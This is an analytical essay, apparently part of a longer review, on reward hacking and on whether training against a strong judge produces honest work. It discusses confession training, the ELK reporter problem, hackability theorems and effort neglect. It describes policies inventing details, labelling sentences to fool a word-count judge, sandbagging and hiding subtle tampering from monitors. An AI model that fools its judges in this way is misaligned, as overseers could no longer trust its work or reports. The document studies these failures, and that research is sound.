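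Without a monitor, the policy learned to fill its biographies with invented details. The score for the number of claims rose from 0.30 to 0.96 out of 1, while the share of supported claims fell from 23% to 11%. The reward for extra detail exceeded the penalty for false claims, so the policy didn't have to get its inventions past the fact-checker.

Removing the double weight wouldn't have entirely solved the problem. With the three scores weighted equally, the biographies full of inventions earn 1.46, while those of a policy trained without the loophole earn about 1.40 (the sum of its average scores). The judge for writing quality was told to check the facts, but it had no Wikipedia entry to check them against, and the score it gave fell only from 0.47 to 0.39.

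The original language-model monitor did not prevent the inventions. The redesigned one cut the hacking rate by 86 percentage points and eliminated the behaviour as Wong and colleagues defined it. Most of the benefit came from the more capable judge and the more sensitive threshold. With this monitor, the share of supported claims ended at 32%, compared with 11% without a monitor and 49% when the loophole was absent. The redesigned probe reduced hacking by only 9 points. It had caught 68% of the inventions in its original data but only about 30% of those that emerged in training.

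All these results come from one small model and three loopholes that the researchers knew about in advance. This let them label every exploit and set the language-model monitors' thresholds using examples of the behaviour they wanted to catch. A developer who doesn't know what the policy will find can't calibrate a monitor this way, and a larger policy might be better at evading monitors. Wong and colleagues add that no method removed hacking completely without some loss of performance.

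### What a claim about a "strong enough" judge must specify

If a judge counts as strong enough only when training against it produces competent work, the optimistic claim is true by definition. Whenever a policy hacked its reward, a defender could reply that the judge wasn't strong enough. To make the claim testable, we have to describe the judge independently of the result and specify the policy and the training, because robustness depends on all three.

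The description should start with the task, what the judge checks, and any requirements it doesn't check. It should give the judge's error rates for good and bad outputs separately. In the medical chat, Qwen3 235B had a static accuracy of 65% but caught only 14% of the exploits. A monitor that flagged nothing would have been right about 61% of the time on the same mix of outputs.

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and testing model-based judges with inputs designed to mislead them. These checks can still miss a loss of robustness. In the run described earlier, in which a probe gradually stopped flagging honest work, the probe's accuracy on the policy's outputs rose even though it had become much worse at catching exploits. Scoring the judge on a fixed set of known exploits before and after training would reveal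 such a loss.

The claim also has to specify how often the policy solves the task at the start, how long training lasts, and how much the judge's verdict raises or lowers the reward. Testing it requires a standard of success that doesn't rely on the training judge, and enough seeds to tell a reliable result from a lucky run.

For instance, someone could claim that Qwen3-4B, trained with GLM 5.1 as the monitor and a penalty of 3 points, will produce more exploits than correct programs in at most one of ten 400-step runs on coding problems that it initially solves 20% of the time. Ten runs could disprove this claim. If it held, we still wouldn't know whether GLM 5.1 is strong enough for a larger policy, a longer run or harder problems.

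## The argument that truth is cheaper than deception

Even a precise claim about a strong judge needs a reason to expect competent work to win. The usual reason is that deceiving a judge is hard and gets harder as the judge checks more. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

- Checking work is easier than producing it, so a judge can supervise tasks that it could not do itself.
- A false account has to agree with everything the judge can check. It therefore costs more as the judge's reach grows, while a true account costs about the same as before.
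- Training settles on the cheaper behaviour.

If all these premises hold for a task, a strong enough judge makes honesty easier than deception, and training moves the model towards honesty. But each premise holds for only some tasks.

### Where the premises hold and where they fail

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 are right. A judge can confirm a bug in a program just as easily, by running the program on one input where it fails. Confirming that the program has no bugs is much harder, because the judge has to rule out a failure on every possible input, which can take more work than writing the program. Competent work has to be free of serious faults, so checking it is often more like ruling out every bug than like confirming one.

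A false account does sometimes become harder to produce when the judge can check more. A table of three stored answers was enough to pass the three-number prime test described earlier. If the judge instead draws its test numbers at random from the first million, a table that is sure to pass needs a million entries. A function that searches for divisors still needs only a few lines, so the honest program becomes the easier one to write. But extra tests don't make it any harder to cheat by redefining the function that runs them.

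In the premise about training, "cheaper" has to mean "more reliably rewarded", because the reward usually ignores effort. The argument therefore holds only if the judge rejects elaborate lies more often than true accounts. Suppose a false account needs ten invented details, and each has an independent 95% chance of surviving the judge's checks. The whole account survives about 60% of the time, so a true account that the judge nearly always accepts earns much more reward on average. If the judge accepts the bare statement that all tests passed, a lie needs no invented details and this advantage disappears.

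### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) is the clearest modern statement of the argument. It describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking, one of the company's reasoning models. After the model answers a user, a system message asks it to report on that answer. In the report, the model lists the instructions and constraints the answer should have satisfied, assesses whether it satisfied each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

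A separate reward model scores the report for completeness and accuracy, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer. A policy that cheated on a programming test keeps the reward it got by cheating and earns more by admitting it. The reward model doesn't need an answer key, so developers can add confessions to ordinary training tasks instead of building special ones.

Barak and colleagues grant that a policy could hack the confession reward too, and they point out that confessions would be unnecessary with an unhackable judge. They claim only that honesty is "the path of least resistance" to the confession reward.

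Their example is a hard programming problem on which an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and an attempt to hack the judge has a 50% chance of succeeding, so hacking is the better way to earn the task reward. Suppose the policy hacks, and falsely denying it would fool the confession judge half the time. The policy could instead admit the hack and show how it beat the tests. If the judge can verify such an admission more than half the time, admitting the hack earns a higher expected confession reward than denying it.

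In general, let v be the probability that the judge accepts a true admission and h the probability that it accepts a false denial. If both earn the same reward when accepted, honesty pays better when

v > h.

Unlike the break-even condition for coding, the one for honesty doesn't depend on the solve rate. A policy that solves 10% of the problems, or none of them, may still be able to admit its cheating almost every time. The judge can also miss most lies. If it accepts 97% of true admissions and 95% of false denials, honesty still earns more reward.

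Barak and colleagues give two reasons to expect v to be high. First, a policy that cheated intentionally can supply the evidence. Second, a confession names the fault, and checking one named fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault, just as it is easier to show that a program has a particular bug than to show that it has none. They expect the most blatant misconduct to be the easiest to prove.

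### One weak judge, two opposite results

The OpenAI researchers tested this by deliberately using a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The tasks required text with a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. In one example, a user wanted a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, in sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The policy wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, regardless of its actual length.

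Labels like these helped the policy fool the judge. OpenAI reports that the policy's accuracy rose according to the weak judge but fell according to a stronger evaluator. Its confessions, however, became more accurate, and by the end of training it admitted nearly 100% of its failures to follow the word counts. In the chef example, the policy mentioned the labels in its confession and said that the letter had not met the requirement.

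Barak and colleagues report that confessions were also highly accurate when the answer had followed the instructions, so the policy apparently did not reach that figure by confessing to everything. Their explanation for this accuracy is that even a judge that counts badly can check a sentence once the confession points to it.

This is good evidence for the argument because a convenient lie was available. The judge was increasingly accepting the false labels on the answers, so a confession that repeated them would presumably have had a good chance of being accepted too. But the experiment was not repeated with confessions left unrewarded, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the reward. The fault was also simple enough for anybody to check by counting.

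The broader tests used tasks designed to provoke misconduct such as hacking, hallucination and scheming. OpenAI found that, on average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time. This appears to be a share of all answers, including those that followed the instructions. If half the answers broke the instructions, about 9% of the violations would go unconfessed.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved round of training. After training, the model was more likely to report its misconduct as a failure to meet an objective, whereas before it had often said it was unsure whether the misconduct had happened. This made the reports clearer and more useful. But the model apparently left nothing out deliberately even before training, so these tests provide little evidence about whether the reward can overcome a strong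 incentive to lie.

In one test of sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose, the researchers told the model that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. The model's confessions seemed to get worse with training, but when the researchers read the apparent failures, most were borderline. The model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the threshold. This may be partly because a judge can check that an answer is wrong much more easily than it can check why the model gave it, though the researchers don't test this.

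Most of the other failures came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't recognised its mistake. This is reassuring about deception, but it limits what confessions can reveal about the quality of the work. A program with a subtle bug is just as bad for the user when the model didn't detect the bug. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may confess honestly to what developers ask about and still omit problems nobody thought to ask about.

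### When the confession reports no fault

The judge can check an admission of cheating by looking for the fault it describes. But to verify a statement that there was no cheating, the judge has to search the whole original answer for faults, just as it would without a confession. Critics of the proposal therefore expect it to work for blatant cheating and to become less useful as the cheating gets harder to see.

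The condition v > h can fail when a fault is subtle, because subtlety raises h and lowers v. Suppose a policy has tampered with a measurement in a way that takes specialist knowledge to understand. The judge would detect the tampering unaided in only 1 case in 1,000, so h is 99.9%. It accepts a true explanation of the tampering 95% of the time and marks the rest as inaccurate, so v is 95%. Hiding the tampering therefore earns more on average than admitting it, even though the judge would usually have accepted the admission.

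A policy can deceive the judge without claiming that its answer is perfect, by admitting a minor formatting error and leaving out the tampering. If the judge scores the report on how completely it covers the faults but can't detect the tampering, the report will look complete. A large penalty for serious omissions helps only if the judge sometimes discovers them.

A good reply to this objection is that the policy can't predict exactly what the judge will detect. A lie that depends on a wrong prediction earns nothing, while telling the truth requires no such prediction. Developers can increase this advantage by giving the judge more computing time than the policy, or by varying what it checks. The advantage shrinks as the policy gets better at predicting the judge.

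### A reporter that predicts the judge

The same problem appears in an older thought experiment from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), in which an AI system guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a planned series of actions and predicts what a camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the system learns to choose plans whose videos they will like. Some of those plans keep the diamond safe, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera and produce videos that look just as good.

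The predictor can predict such a video correctly only if its calculations reflect the tampering in some way. To extract that information, the researchers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the right answer.

Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. A "direct translator" finds the relevant facts in the predictor's state and puts them into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that. The two agree whenever people can tell what happened. If a plan makes the video show the diamond in place after it has been stolen, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

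Mistakes in the training answers can make matters worse. Suppose people get 5% of the questions wrong in a predictable way. The direct translator matches their answers 95% of the time, while a perfect human simulator matches them every time, so training favours the simulator.

One possible fix is to train on cases where somebody knows about hidden tampering. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the building, try to fool the other people watching, and supply the true answers. Similarly, a developer could plant subtle cheats in confession training and reward the policy for reporting them. This defeats a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer. But a reporter could instead imitate an ideal observer who thinks of every trick a human might try. It would pass these tests and still fail to report tampering that relied on physics no human understood.

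### Making the simulator more expensive

Because the two reporters can earn the same training score, Christiano and colleagues look for another way to separate them. One idea is to penalise the reporter for the computation it uses. The human simulator has to run a model of human reasoning for every question, whereas the direct translator might only have to look up an answer that the predictor has already worked out. The penalty makes training favour behaviour that uses less computation, instead of relying on an assumption that it does.

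The trouble is that the two costs depend on different things. Let T be the cost of translating the predictor's state and H the cost of simulating the human. The penalty favours the truth only when

T < H.

T can grow as the predictor gets larger and represents the world less like we do. H depends mainly on how complicated human reasoning is, so it may stay about the same. A person watching the video sees a diamond, but if the predictor represents the room as an enormous collection of particles, the translator may have to combine a great many variables to answer even a simple question about the diamond. The researchers mention a predictor with 10¹³ variables.

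A penalty on the reporter's complexity has the same problem. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator only needs a mapping between the predictor's concepts and ours. That mapping is probably simpler than the model of human reasoning when the predictor is small, but it may be more complex when the predictor is large.

The penalty on computation is more likely to work, because the translator can reuse the predictor's work, and a larger predictor may offer more work to reuse. Simulating human reasoning exactly would also be impossible on some problems, such as recovering a message from strong encryption. But the simulator only has to match the translator on the training questions, and both might fail on an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues don't rule out a set of questions that would make the translator reliably need less computation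 than the simulator, and they find this approach more hopeful than those they had considered earlier.

A stronger judge is harder to simulate, which raises H, and a larger policy can raise T. Telling the truth may therefore be easier than deception for one policy and harder for another, even if the judge is the same.

The researchers also consider penalizing the reporter for how much of the predictor's calculation it reads. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that a robber takes the diamond, while the simulator seems to need the finished video. Their counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera perfectly and then decides whether to steal. The predictor can then work out what people will believe before it works out what happens to the diamond, so a dishonest reporter can stop reading sooner than an honest one.

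Another proposal compares the reporter's answers across many similar situations. If two plans produce almost the same video but only one involves visible tampering, a reporter that mentions tampering only in the visible case looks suspicious. A dishonest reporter would have to keep many answers consistent with one another, so honesty might be the easiest way to pass. This is the strongest form of the premise about false accounts, because each comparison gives the judge more to check.

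Christiano and colleagues suspect that some false but consistent set of answers always exists. They also argue that finding one could take little computation in some cases, because the difficulty depends mostly on what humans can check, not on how complex the predictor is. They consider this argument far from conclusive and think some consistency check might still give truthful answers a large advantage.

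The Alignment Research Center, which proposed the thought experiment, then offered prizes for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describes 197 proposals, of which 32 won prizes. One group of proposals would reward answers that vary between worlds with identical videos, because the direct translator's answers differ between two such worlds while the simulator's stay the same. But a dishonest reporter could vary its answers without making them true, by using the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to choose among the stories a human would find plausible.

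Other proposals would penalise a reporter if another AI could use it to predict human beliefs. A simulator could escape that penalty by scrambling its own workings. In both cases, the Alignment Research Center assumes that simulating a human takes much less computation than translating the predictor's state, so a simulator would still need less computation even with an extra trick. Nobody has shown that this assumption holds for real language models.

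These counterexamples are meant to show that a method isn't guaranteed to work. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails, however unlikely, because they want methods that keep working as AI systems become more capable than people. Christiano put the chance that such a solution exists at perhaps 50%. The counterexamples refute the claim that truth is always easier than deception, but they don't show how often it is easier in ordinary training. The confession experiments give evidence about ordinary training, but mostly for faults that a judge can easily confirm.

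### From admitting a fault to doing the task well

Training a policy to admit one kind of fault may lead it to admit others. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier research in which models that learned to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also admitted to hidden objectives in adversarial tests. But admitting a fault and avoiding it are different skills. In the word-count experiment, the same policy, under the same judge, got better at admitting faults during training while its answers got worse.

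Confessions and tasks differ in how often an honest attempt succeeds. A policy that has cheated can usually describe how it cheated, so an honest confession succeeds most of the time. The same policy may have only a 10% chance of solving the problem honestly. If the judge can be fooled half the time, cheating on the task then earns five times the expected reward of honest work, before any penalties. The argument from confessions gives no reason to expect this to change unless the policy gets better at the task or the judge gets harder to fool.

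Some tasks share the useful features of a confession. In factoring, for example, the judge can multiply the proposed factors and immediately see whether the answer is right. A policy that can sometimes find the factors will earn more by looking for them than by bluffing. A research summary is harder to judge. Each quotation may be easy to check, but the judge would have to read widely to discover that the summary left out the most important study. Training methods that set a second model against the first, such as debate, are meant to give the judge evidence that the task doesn't supply.

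Penalising a policy for the cheating it confesses to, in the hope of improving its work, would undermine its reason for confessing. Suppose a report earns 1 point if the judge accepts it, and the judge accepts every true confession and half of all false denials. Confessing then earns half a point more on average than denying. If the developer deducts more than half a point from the task reward for each confessed exploit, denial becomes the better choice. In general, the deduction must stay below v − h, the difference between the judge's acceptance rates for true confessions and false denials. This difference is smallest for the subtle faults that developers most need to hear about.

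Keeping the two rewards separate avoids this problem but leaves the reward for cheating in place. Barak and colleagues accept that confessions report misconduct without preventing it. *Split Personality Training* adds that confession training changes the same weights that produce ordinary answers, so it could in theory make the policy worse at its main task.

Confessions could still help indirectly. If a policy reports that it passed a test by exploiting a bug, developers can fix the bug before the next round of training, which strengthens the judge without punishing the confession. This works only if the policy recognises what it did, so developers would get no warning when a program passes by accident because the test suite checks too little.

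## The argument that every finite judge leaves gaps

Developers can fix the loopholes that a policy reports, but the counterclaim predicts that there will always be others. It can also be written as three premises:

- The quality of most work has more aspects than any judge measures.
- Training improves the aspects that the judge measures.
- The aspects that the judge doesn't measure therefore suffer.

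The first premise is hard to dispute for any task more complicated than simple arithmetic, and the second describes what training is for. The third doesn't follow from the other two, because a policy could improve what the judge measures and leave everything else unchanged. The third premise needs a reason why improving one aspect of the work would harm another.

### How strict "unhackable" is

The theorem by Skalse and colleagues, described earlier, is the usual starting point. For any policy π, let J₁(π) be the average reward from the judge and J₂(π) the average true reward. In symbols, the judge's reward is hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

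J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If no such pair exists, the judge's reward is unhackable, and raising it cannot lower the true reward. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable judge may still ignore some differences that matter.

A judge can ignore part of a task without making the reward hackable. Suppose the cleaning robot's owner values all three rooms equally, but the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. Skalse and colleagues show that this reward, which leaves out a third of the job, is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. The robot earns more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the kitchen, but the owner is indifferent between those two, so the reward doesn't reverse any of the owner's preferences.

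If the robot can act partly at random, a harmless tie between two policies can become a reversal, in which the judge gives more reward to the policy that is worse for the owner. If the robot cleans the attic on 60% of days and does nothing else, it earns 0.6 on average from the judge, and the owner also gets 0.6. If it instead cleans only the kitchen, every day, it earns nothing from the judge, but the owner gets 1.

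The theorem generalises this to any set of policies that contains every small variation on some policy. The problem remains even if the set includes only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that are almost deterministic.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a more general proof that makes the reason easier to see. At any policy, there is a direction of change that raises the judge's reward fastest and a direction that raises the true reward fastest. Unless these directions are the same at every policy, some small change to some policy will raise the judge's reward and lower the true reward.

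But training may never make that change, because the definition covers every possible way of improving the score and training takes only one of them. Suppose the robot cleans each room on half of all days. Cleaning the attic on 60% of days and the kitchen on 30% would raise the judge's reward by 0.1 and lower the owner's by 0.1. But cleaning the kitchen less does nothing to raise the judge's reward. A robot that followed this reward would clean the attic and bedroom more often and the kitchen as often as before, which would also be better for the owner.

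A hackable reward can have the same best policy as the true reward. In another of Skalse and colleagues' examples, the judge gives one point for each room cleaned, while the owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 3. Cleaning the attic and bedroom earns more from the judge than cleaning only the kitchen (2 against 1), but is worth less to the owner (2.5 against 3), so the judge's reward is hackable. Yet cleaning all three rooms is best under both rewards, so a robot that learned to maximise the judge's reward would do what the owner wanted. The disagreement matters only if the robot can't clean all three rooms or stops learning too early.

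Skalse and colleagues also prove that, for any finite set of policies, there is an unhackable reward that ranks some policies above others but doesn't rank them all exactly as the true reward does. The proof gradually changes the true reward into its opposite and stops as soon as two policies that the true reward ranks differently become tied, before any pair's order is reversed.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this result slightly. A policy's visit counts record how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less, and the proof fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line. This would happen, for example, with three robots that are identical except that one never cleans the attic, one cleans it half the time, and one always cleans it. Any reward ranks them in that order, in reverse, or all equal, so it can't make two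 of them equal without making all three equal. The correction excludes such cases and leaves the broader conclusions intact.

The finite result gives developers little reassurance. A language model's parameters are stored with limited precision, so it technically has only finitely many possible policies. But the theorem shows only that some suitable reward exists, not how to find it, and there is no reason to think that a judge built for other purposes would provide it.

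It may be more useful to ask how large the reversals can be. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does this for world models, which predict the consequences of actions, and one step of its proof also applies to judges. Suppose the judge's average score, out of 100, is within 5 points of the true value for every policy. If one policy is really more than 5 points better than another, the judge can never score the better one more than 5 points below the other, because the two errors together would have to exceed 10 points.

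The difficult condition is that the bound must hold for every policy that training could produce, including one like the "python" policy described earlier, which scored close to the maximum although almost all its answers were wrong.

Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. The definition gives behaviours that training would almost never produce the same weight as likely ones. The researchers don't expect a robot to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, for example, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would undervalue doing so. They are more worried about simple behaviours that have a high true reward but get a low score from the judge. A policy might learn these early, making the judge look trustworthy, and then abandon them as training continued.

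### Why limited effort leads to neglect

A robot with only an hour a day has a reason to neglect the kitchen, because time spent there is time away from the rooms that count toward its reward. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that workers with several tasks likewise shift effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. A teacher whose pay depends on arithmetic scores may spend less time on essays, even if the school cares about both.

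Wang and Huang (2026) apply this model to AI systems in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They start from four assumptions that they think no alignment researcher would deny: quality has at least two dimensions, the judge measures fewer dimensions than quality has, the system responds to the judge, and the system's resources are limited. They add a fifth assumption for systems that use tools.

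In their model, the policy divides a fixed budget of effort among the aspects of its work. More effort on an aspect always improves it, but with diminishing returns. The true value of the work is the sum of the qualities, each multiplied by its importance wᵢ. The policy, however, behaves as if the weight on each aspect were

λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the judge measures it, and

(1 − λ)wᵢ if the judge doesn't.

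Here rᵢ is the weight the judge gives to the aspect. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the judge drives the policy's behaviour. The rest of its behaviour follows the true goal, which the policy is assumed to have partly absorbed. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing how a system behaves with and without evaluation. They don't claim that the system calculates these weights.

The main proposition is that the policy puts too little effort into the unmeasured aspects, so the total value is lower than the same effort could have produced. These aspects lose effort to the others because they have the lowest weight relative to their importance.

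The proposition doesn't give the size of the loss, but a simple case does. Suppose the work has two equally important aspects, the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the judge measures only the first, with the correct weight. The policy then behaves as if the weights were 1 and 1 − λ. With square-root returns, it divides its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights, and it achieves a fraction

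(2 − λ) / √(2(1 + (1 − λ)²))

of the best possible value.

| Extent to which the judge drives behaviour (λ) | Effort spent on the unmeasured aspect | Shortfall in unmeasured quality | Total value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 86% | 23% |

When the judge drives half of the behaviour, overall quality falls by about 5%, which many developers would accept. When it drives nine tenths, the policy almost abandons the unmeasured aspect, but overall quality falls by only 23% because the model adds the two qualities together and the measured one has improved. Adding them understates the loss for some tasks, since good writing does little to make up for omitting a fatal drug interaction from a medical answer.

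The shortfalls in the table compare the policy with an ideal use of the same effort, not with the policy before training. Suppose training also makes the policy more capable, so that it achieves as much as it once would have with four times the effort, which doubles each quality. At λ = 0.5, the unmeasured quality would be 0.89, higher than the 0.71 that an ideal division of the original effort would have given. An aspect can therefore be neglected and still improve. The third premise is too strong if it means that unmeasured aspects get worse during training, though in this model they always fall short of what they could have been.

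Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a harsher result in 2020. Skalse and colleagues summarise it as showing that, with diminishing returns and rising opportunity costs, a reward that covers only some of what matters can lead to arbitrarily low true reward. In Wang and Huang's model, by contrast, the quality of a neglected aspect can't fall below zero.

Wang and Huang use a "distortion index" to predict, before a system is deployed, which aspects will get too much attention. The index is an aspect's effective weight divided by its true weight. They apply it to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. If human raters struggle to tell a pleasing wrong answer from an uncomfortable right one, a reward model trained on their choices will overvalue user satisfaction, and the policy will overinvest in it.

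They also state that, when all aspects have the same returns, a measured aspect receives too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1. The two-aspect example contradicts this. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the judge gives the measured aspect a weight of 0.8 instead of 1. That aspect's index is then 0.9, but the policy puts 76% of its effort into it, when 50% would be best. Whether an aspect receives too much effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other aspects, and the unmeasured aspect's index is only 0.5.

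### More tools, more to check

An AI agent that can search the web, run code and send emails can go wrong in more ways than one that only writes text. It can misuse each tool, and it can also combine tools badly, for instance by emailing a figure before the code that checks it has finished running. Wang and Huang's fifth assumption is that T tools create at least

T + αT(T − 1)/2

aspects of quality: one for each tool, and one for each pair of tools that interact in a way that matters. The constant α is the share of pairs that do.

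The number of pairs of tools grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly, the share of aspects the judge covers approaches zero. Suppose each tool counts as one aspect, a fifth of the pairs each add another, and the judge can check two aspects per tool. With 10 tools there are 19 aspects, and the judge can check them all. With 100 tools there are 1,090, and it can check 18% of them. With 1,000 tools it can check only 2%.

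Wang and Huang regard this as the normal case because each new tool takes about the same effort to connect, but testing it with all the existing tools takes more effort each time. But their calculation counts every aspect equally. If a few combinations of tools account for most of the possible harm, a judge could cover most of what matters by checking only those.

They also conclude, citing their main proposition, that the distortion keeps growing as coverage falls. The proposition shows only that there is some loss. Whether the loss grows depends on how the judge's influence is spread. The figures below extend the square-root example to many equally important aspects, with λ = 0.5.

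| Share of aspects measured | Value lost if each measured aspect keeps the same weight | Value lost if the judge's total weight stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 4% | 45% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

In the middle column, a judge that measures very little has very little influence, so the policy divides most of its effort as it would under the true goal. In the last column, all of the judge's influence falls on a few aspects, and the policy neglects nearly everything else. Ordinary training is probably closer to the last column, because a judge's scores don't usually shrink when it checks less, and GRPO rescales the rewards within each group anyway. Wang and Huang's conclusion is therefore plausible, but it depends on an assumption about the judge's total weight that they don't state.

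A single judge that reads everything the agent did and gives one overall score could avoid the counting problem. Wang and Huang argue that such a judge covers even less than a detailed checklist, because one score is only one dimension of feedback. This confuses the number of scores a judge gives with the number of things it considers. If a judge scored the cleaning robot by the total value of the rooms it cleaned, maximising that score would produce exactly what the owner wants. In Wang and Huang's own model, too, the effective weights equal the true ones if every aspect counts towards the reward in proportion to its importance. The difficulty with an overall score is that the judge may overlook some aspects or weigh them wrongly.

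If Wang and Huang's argument is right, giving the same base model more tools should make it do worse on aspects of quality that nobody evaluates. This prediction is testable, but they leave the experiment to future work.

### When good scores require good work

So far the model has treated each aspect as a separate job, but the same work often improves several at once. Wang and Huang acknowledge that unmeasured aspects may "free-ride" on effort put into measured ones. They argue that this reduces the neglect of unmeasured aspects but does not eliminate it, as long as at least one of them is imperfectly correlated with everything the judge measures.

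Free-riding can shrink or remove the loss in the two-aspect example. Suppose each unit of effort on the measured aspect also counts as a fifth of a unit towards the unmeasured one. When the judge drives nine tenths of the behaviour, the loss falls from 23% to 3.5%. If each unit counts as half a unit, the loss disappears. Putting all the effort into the measured aspect is then best for both the judge's score and the true value, even though the policy could still improve the unmeasured aspect directly. Wang and Huang's claim that some neglect always remains therefore does not hold in general.

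This means the optimistic claim could hold even if the judge covers only part of the task. A program that passes tests on randomly chosen inputs, as in the earlier prime-number example, will probably also work on untested inputs. The same tests do little for readability, because a correct program can still be almost impossible for a colleague to maintain. A partial judge therefore has to measure qualities that a policy can't achieve while neglecting the rest.

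### From a gap to an exploit

Neglect is different from the exploits described earlier. In Wang and Huang's main model, the policy can raise its score only by producing more of the quality that the judge measures. It can't, for example, overwrite the tests. The proposition therefore predicts that a policy will do the measured parts of a task well and the rest badly, but not that it will cheat.

The two problems need different remedies. In a research summary, a better fact-checker would catch an invented study but not the omission of a real one. To discourage such omissions, the judge would have to check whether the search was thorough.

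Wang and Huang discuss deception only as a conjecture. They suppose that a policy can put some of its effort into making its work harder to assess. A weak policy wouldn't do this, because its first units of effort bring large returns when they go into the task. As the policy becomes more capable, further honest work brings smaller returns, and beyond some threshold the policy gains more by obscuring its work. Results could then get worse as the policy improved, which they call a "capability trap".

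They acknowledge that their proof is incomplete. Its conclusion depends on how quickly the gains from obscuring the work grow compared with the gains from doing it. A judge that is hard to confuse, or that gives low scores to work it can't follow, would reduce the gains from obscurity and so raise the threshold. The two original claims disagree, in effect, about whether developers can raise the threshold as fast as policies improve.

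Even a gap that allows outright cheating may go unused, because the policy never samples the trick or because honest work earns more. Skalse and colleagues mention experiments from 2022 in which Alexander Pan and colleagues deliberately built flawed rewards for several environments. Training led to reward hacking in five of the nine settings. That is often enough to be a serious concern, but in the other four settings the policy did not exploit the known flaw.

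### Systems that aim at the score

Some alignment researchers have a different reason to expect AI systems to exploit gaps. They argue that a capable system whose goal is a high evaluation will look for the evaluator's mistakes, since a mistake in its favour serves that goal just as well as good work does.

Part of the argument is statistical. Suppose a system considers several equally good plans, and a judge rates each with a normally distributed random error that has a standard deviation of one point. If the system picks the highest-rated of 3 plans, the judge will have overrated it by about 0.8 points on average. With 100 plans the average is 2.5 points, and with 1,000 it is 3.2. The more plans the system considers, the more error inflates the top rating, an effect called the optimizer's curse.

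Searching through more plans can still improve the choice, even though the curse makes the judge overrate the chosen plan. If the plans' real quality varies as much as the rating errors do, the chosen plan's real quality is about 0.6 points above average with 3 options, 1.8 with 100 and 2.3 with 1,000.

Rare, enormous errors are more dangerous. Suppose one plan in a million is worthless but the judge gives it top marks. A system that considers three random plans will almost never find such a plan, while one that considers a million has a 63% chance of finding one. A system that understands how the judge works could search for such plans deliberately.

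The researchers who make this argument illustrate it with two schoolchildren. One wants to work hard, and the other wants his mother to think he works hard. While she can see through him, the two behave much the same. Once the second child becomes cleverer than she is, he can do better by learning what impresses her, while the first has no reason to. The researchers conclude that designers shouldn't build systems whose goal is a good evaluation, even if the evaluator is very capable.

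They distinguish this from using a judge in training. Reward makes some behaviours more likely, and a policy rewarded for writing sound code might simply learn to write sound code, without any goal that concerns the judge. The argument therefore supports the counterclaim only if training produces policies that aim at the score itself. Experiments like OpenAI's test with two coding styles, described earlier, are a way to find out whether it does.

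Critics reply that a judge only needs to be robust enough that the system can't find its remaining mistakes. Defenders of the argument doubt that anyone could build such a judge for a system of similar ability that is trying to fool it, even if the judge were somewhat more intelligent than the system. They don't expect checking a plan to be easier than inventing one when the plan was designed to mislead that particular checker, though checking may usually be easier.

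A second objection is that training a system to care about good work for its own sake also depends on the judge. Developers have to reward good work during training, and they will sometimes reward the wrong thing. If the judge occasionally rewards code that only looks well tested, the policy may come to value the appearance of testing and pursue it as single-mindedly as another system would pursue the score. On this view, avoiding systems that aim at the score moves the problem from the judge's mistakes during use to its mistakes during training.

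The defenders answer that two things have to go right for a system that aims at evaluations: it has to acquire that goal, and the evaluator has to withstand its efforts to score well. A system that values good work only has to acquire that value. The critics don't think the number of requirements settles the question, because one large error can do more damage than two small ones.

The two sides also disagree about how each kind of system would treat mistakes. A system that values good work has a reason to correct its own errors of judgement, since they make its work worse, while a system that wants high ratings has a reason to welcome the evaluator's errors. The critics point out that the first system would correct its errors only by its own standards, which training may have got wrong.

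One critic compares the situation to that of charitable funders, who receive many proposals written to impress them. Funders check proposals more carefully as a result, but they don't conclude that grant-making is hopeless. The defenders agree that funders should check carefully, because applicants who write to impress already exist, but they see no reason to build an AI system that behaves like such an applicant.

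## What happened when policies were trained against weaker and stronger judges

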